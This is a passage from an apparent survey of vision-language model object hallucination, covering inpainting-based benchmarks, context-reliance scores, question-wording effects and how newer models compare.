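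$$R = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{erased object}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unrelated object})$$

Suppose a fork has been erased from an image of a dinner table, and a model gives a 35% probability that the image contains a fork and 8% that it contains a giraffe, which was never there. The model's reliance on context is the difference, 0.27, close to the average of 0.274 for the 30 models. Subtracting the second probability removes any general tendency to say yes, along with any effect of the inpainting that is the same for both questions.

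It does not remove traces of the fork itself. Dropping the 20 photographs in which a detector still found the erased object lowered the average reliance to 0.228, so the average for those 20 must have been about 0.46, twice the average for the rest. The detector may also have been responding to context, in which case dropping those photographs removed some real reliance. But the filtered measure predicted errors on unedited photographs better, which suggests the filter mostly removed noise.

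Other researchers check for such traces. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes edited street scenes in which, for example, a car has been removed but the red glare of its taillights remains.

### What the ranking predicts

Mohammad and Younis compared their ranking with how often 18 of the models reported absent objects when answering 558 questions about things the scene suggested in unedited COCO photographs. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.78. It was still 0.77 after they controlled for each model's general tendency to say yes. On DASH-B, a set of web pictures chosen because they make such models report absent objects, the correlation was 0.59, and the tendency to say yes was a better predictor at 0.70.

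Ordinary accuracy poorly predicts how often a model falsely reports objects that the scene suggests. Among the same 18 models, the ranking by these false reports was almost unrelated to the ranking by errors on random objects (correlation −0.15).

The researchers used reliance to choose a model for a new set of photographs without running any model on them. If $E$ is a model's error on ordinary questions and $d$ is the share of new questions for which the scene suggests the wrong answer, the predicted error is

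$$\hat{E} = E + R\,d$$

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.35, while model B has an ordinary error of 9% and a reliance of 0.15. If one question in ten is misleading, A is the better choice, with a predicted error of 8.5% against 10.5% for B. B is better if eight in ten are misleading, because A's predicted error rises to 33% and B's only to 21%.

Mohammad and Younis chose the models in advance and tested them on new photographs from two collections, where 80% of the questions were misleading. On one collection, the model with the lowest ordinary error got 30.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 18.8% for the model chosen with the formula. On the other, COCO, the two models did about equally well, with error rates of 6.6% and 6.4%, although the researchers had predicted an improvement.

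The formula also overestimated errors on COCO, predicting that the models would average about 35% when their actual average was about 8%. Erasing an object may be a harsher test than using a photograph that never contained it, because the object's usual surroundings are still there. The score is therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they will fail.

Some apparent errors were correct answers. Mohammad and Younis checked 837 questions on which at least 27 of the 30 models disagreed with the label. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the ranked models, judged the label wrong in 722 of these, and people who reviewed a small sample of its judgements confirmed most of them. When the flagged questions were removed from an earlier set of OpenImages photographs, the error of the formula's choice fell from 18.4% to 9.1%, and the error of the ordinary choice fell from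 31.2% to 21.4%. The formula's choice still had the lower error, but both models were considerably better than they had appeared under the original labels.

Mohammad and Younis tested more directly how well models recognise an unchanged object on a new background, which erasing the object cannot show. They pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds and tested five chat models and five CLIP-style models. Swapping land for water barely changed accuracy, while misleading text in the picture changed it much more for some models. A model that relies heavily on context in one kind of test may therefore show little background effect in another.

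### Replacing an object's companion

In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the generator FLUX to replace one object in a photograph with another that rarely appears with the remaining objects. For example, they replaced a person on skis with a bear. They made 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals and asked three kinds of question.

The question about the skis is the closest to a background test, because the skis should stay the same while something near them changes. Five open models, including LLaVA-NeXT and Kimi-VL, found objects like the skis 2.8 to 5.4 points less often after the edit. Some of this small drop may come from damage to the objects, since Xu and colleagues enlarged the masks and the generator could have repainted part of the skis.

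A question about the bear tests whether a model misses an object in an odd place. Four of the models missed 7% to 15% of the inserted objects, fewer than most models missed in *ORIC*. The inserted objects were probably easier to recognise because people had discarded poor edits, while *ORIC* deliberately used the smaller objects in each photograph.

The third kind of question was about absent objects that often appear with the person the edit replaced. Kimi-VL correctly rejected 75.2% of these objects before the edit and 85.4% afterwards, so the person's presence had contributed to its false reports. LLaVA-OneVision improved only from 94.8% to 95.0%. The same edit can therefore reduce false reports while making real objects harder to find.

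Much larger sets of this kind are now possible. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) presents 97,722 COCO images with inpainted objects that do or don't fit the scene. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) grades how well each replacement object fits its scene and includes a control for inpainting artifacts.

### The wording of the question

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of two objects that usually appear together, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and asked models about the missing object in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the open models they tested over 1,595 such pictures.

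| Kind of question | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Are there wheels beneath the skateboard? | 57.8 |
| Reminder of what is usual | Skateboards usually have wheels. What is beneath this one? | 69.3 |
| Assumes the object is there | What are the wheels made of? | 55.6 |
| Absurd alternative | Are there wheels or chicken wings beneath it? | 31.6 |

The reminder produced the highest accuracy, although Zhou, Jia and colleagues had expected it to mislead the models. It may have signalled that something was unusual. The absurd alternative reduced accuracy the most, perhaps because it made "wheels" seem the more sensible of the two choices.

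The answer format also matters. Accuracy was 61.5% for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half right, and 22.1% for short written answers. In the published examples, the chicken-wing question requires a written answer, so the format may partly explain its low score. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) distinguishes questions that ask whether an object exists from questions that assume it does, where the model has to point out the error if the object is absent.

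### Does the encoder or the language model cause the error?

According to *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), the visual evidence may be degraded before the language model forms an answer, or it may reach the model but then be overridden by an expectation.

Hosseini and colleagues found similar biases in the image encoder alone, so the language model can't be the only source. They also deleted the image features that covered an object and found that chat models still often reported the object. The second result is weaker evidence of reliance on context, because the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining features may contain traces of the object.

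In other cases, models can see the evidence but still answer wrongly. The solved examples that Wang, Wu and colleagues put in the prompt helped the largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters, even more than the 32-billion-parameter one. The largest model's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples did not change the model's parameters, so it must already have been able to see many of the extra legs and odd colours. These pictures test expectations about objects rather than scenes, but a model that misses a train in an office could be failing for the same reason.

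Models don't always favour their expectations over the picture, either, and a prompt can push them towards one or the other. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models were given an altered picture and had to say what is normally true. Their accuracy fell from at least 86% without a conflict to between 18% and 56% with one, because they reported what the picture showed.

### Do stronger models make fewer errors?

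Stronger models seem less likely to report objects that aren't there, though there are large exceptions. There is less evidence that they miss fewer objects that are there. On the erased objects in *ReactBench*, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 50.1% with 4 billion parameters to 64.5% with 32 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 47.0% with 7 billion to 55.6% with 72 billion. The newer Qwen3.5, with 27 billion, scored 48.0%.

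*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on a particularly strong expectation, that an object has all its essential parts. Guo, Qian and colleagues removed an essential part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, from 118 pictures, mostly with Google's image generator Nano Banana 2. People then discarded failed edits. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

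| Model | Part found in original (%) | Removed part "clearly visible" (%) | "Hard to see" (%) | "Not visible" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 22.9 | 1.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 24.6 | 16.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 16.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score of the ten models in the main comparison, but it was also the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. Most of its errors were answers of "hard to see", so its rank depends on how serious an error one considers that answer. With 118 pictures, the standard error of each score is about 4 points.

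More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 answered 65.3% of questions correctly with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest reasoning setting, a difference that could be due to chance. When Guo and colleagues inserted a simulated detector report that correctly said the part had not been found, Claude's score rose to 57.6%, still well below what it would have scored by trusting the report.

Newer models do better when the expectation is weaker. On RH-Bench, an older test with scenes such as a juice stall without cups, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8%, while the best earlier score was 63.3%.

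Commercial models' descriptions of scenes also still depend on different objects from people's. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from 307 scenes and measured which removal changed a description most. For nineteen open and commercial models, this was the same object as for people in 57% to 65% of the scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73%. The models' descriptions depended more on large and central objects. The models can therefore easily leave out a small object in an odd place, even when they could find it if asked.
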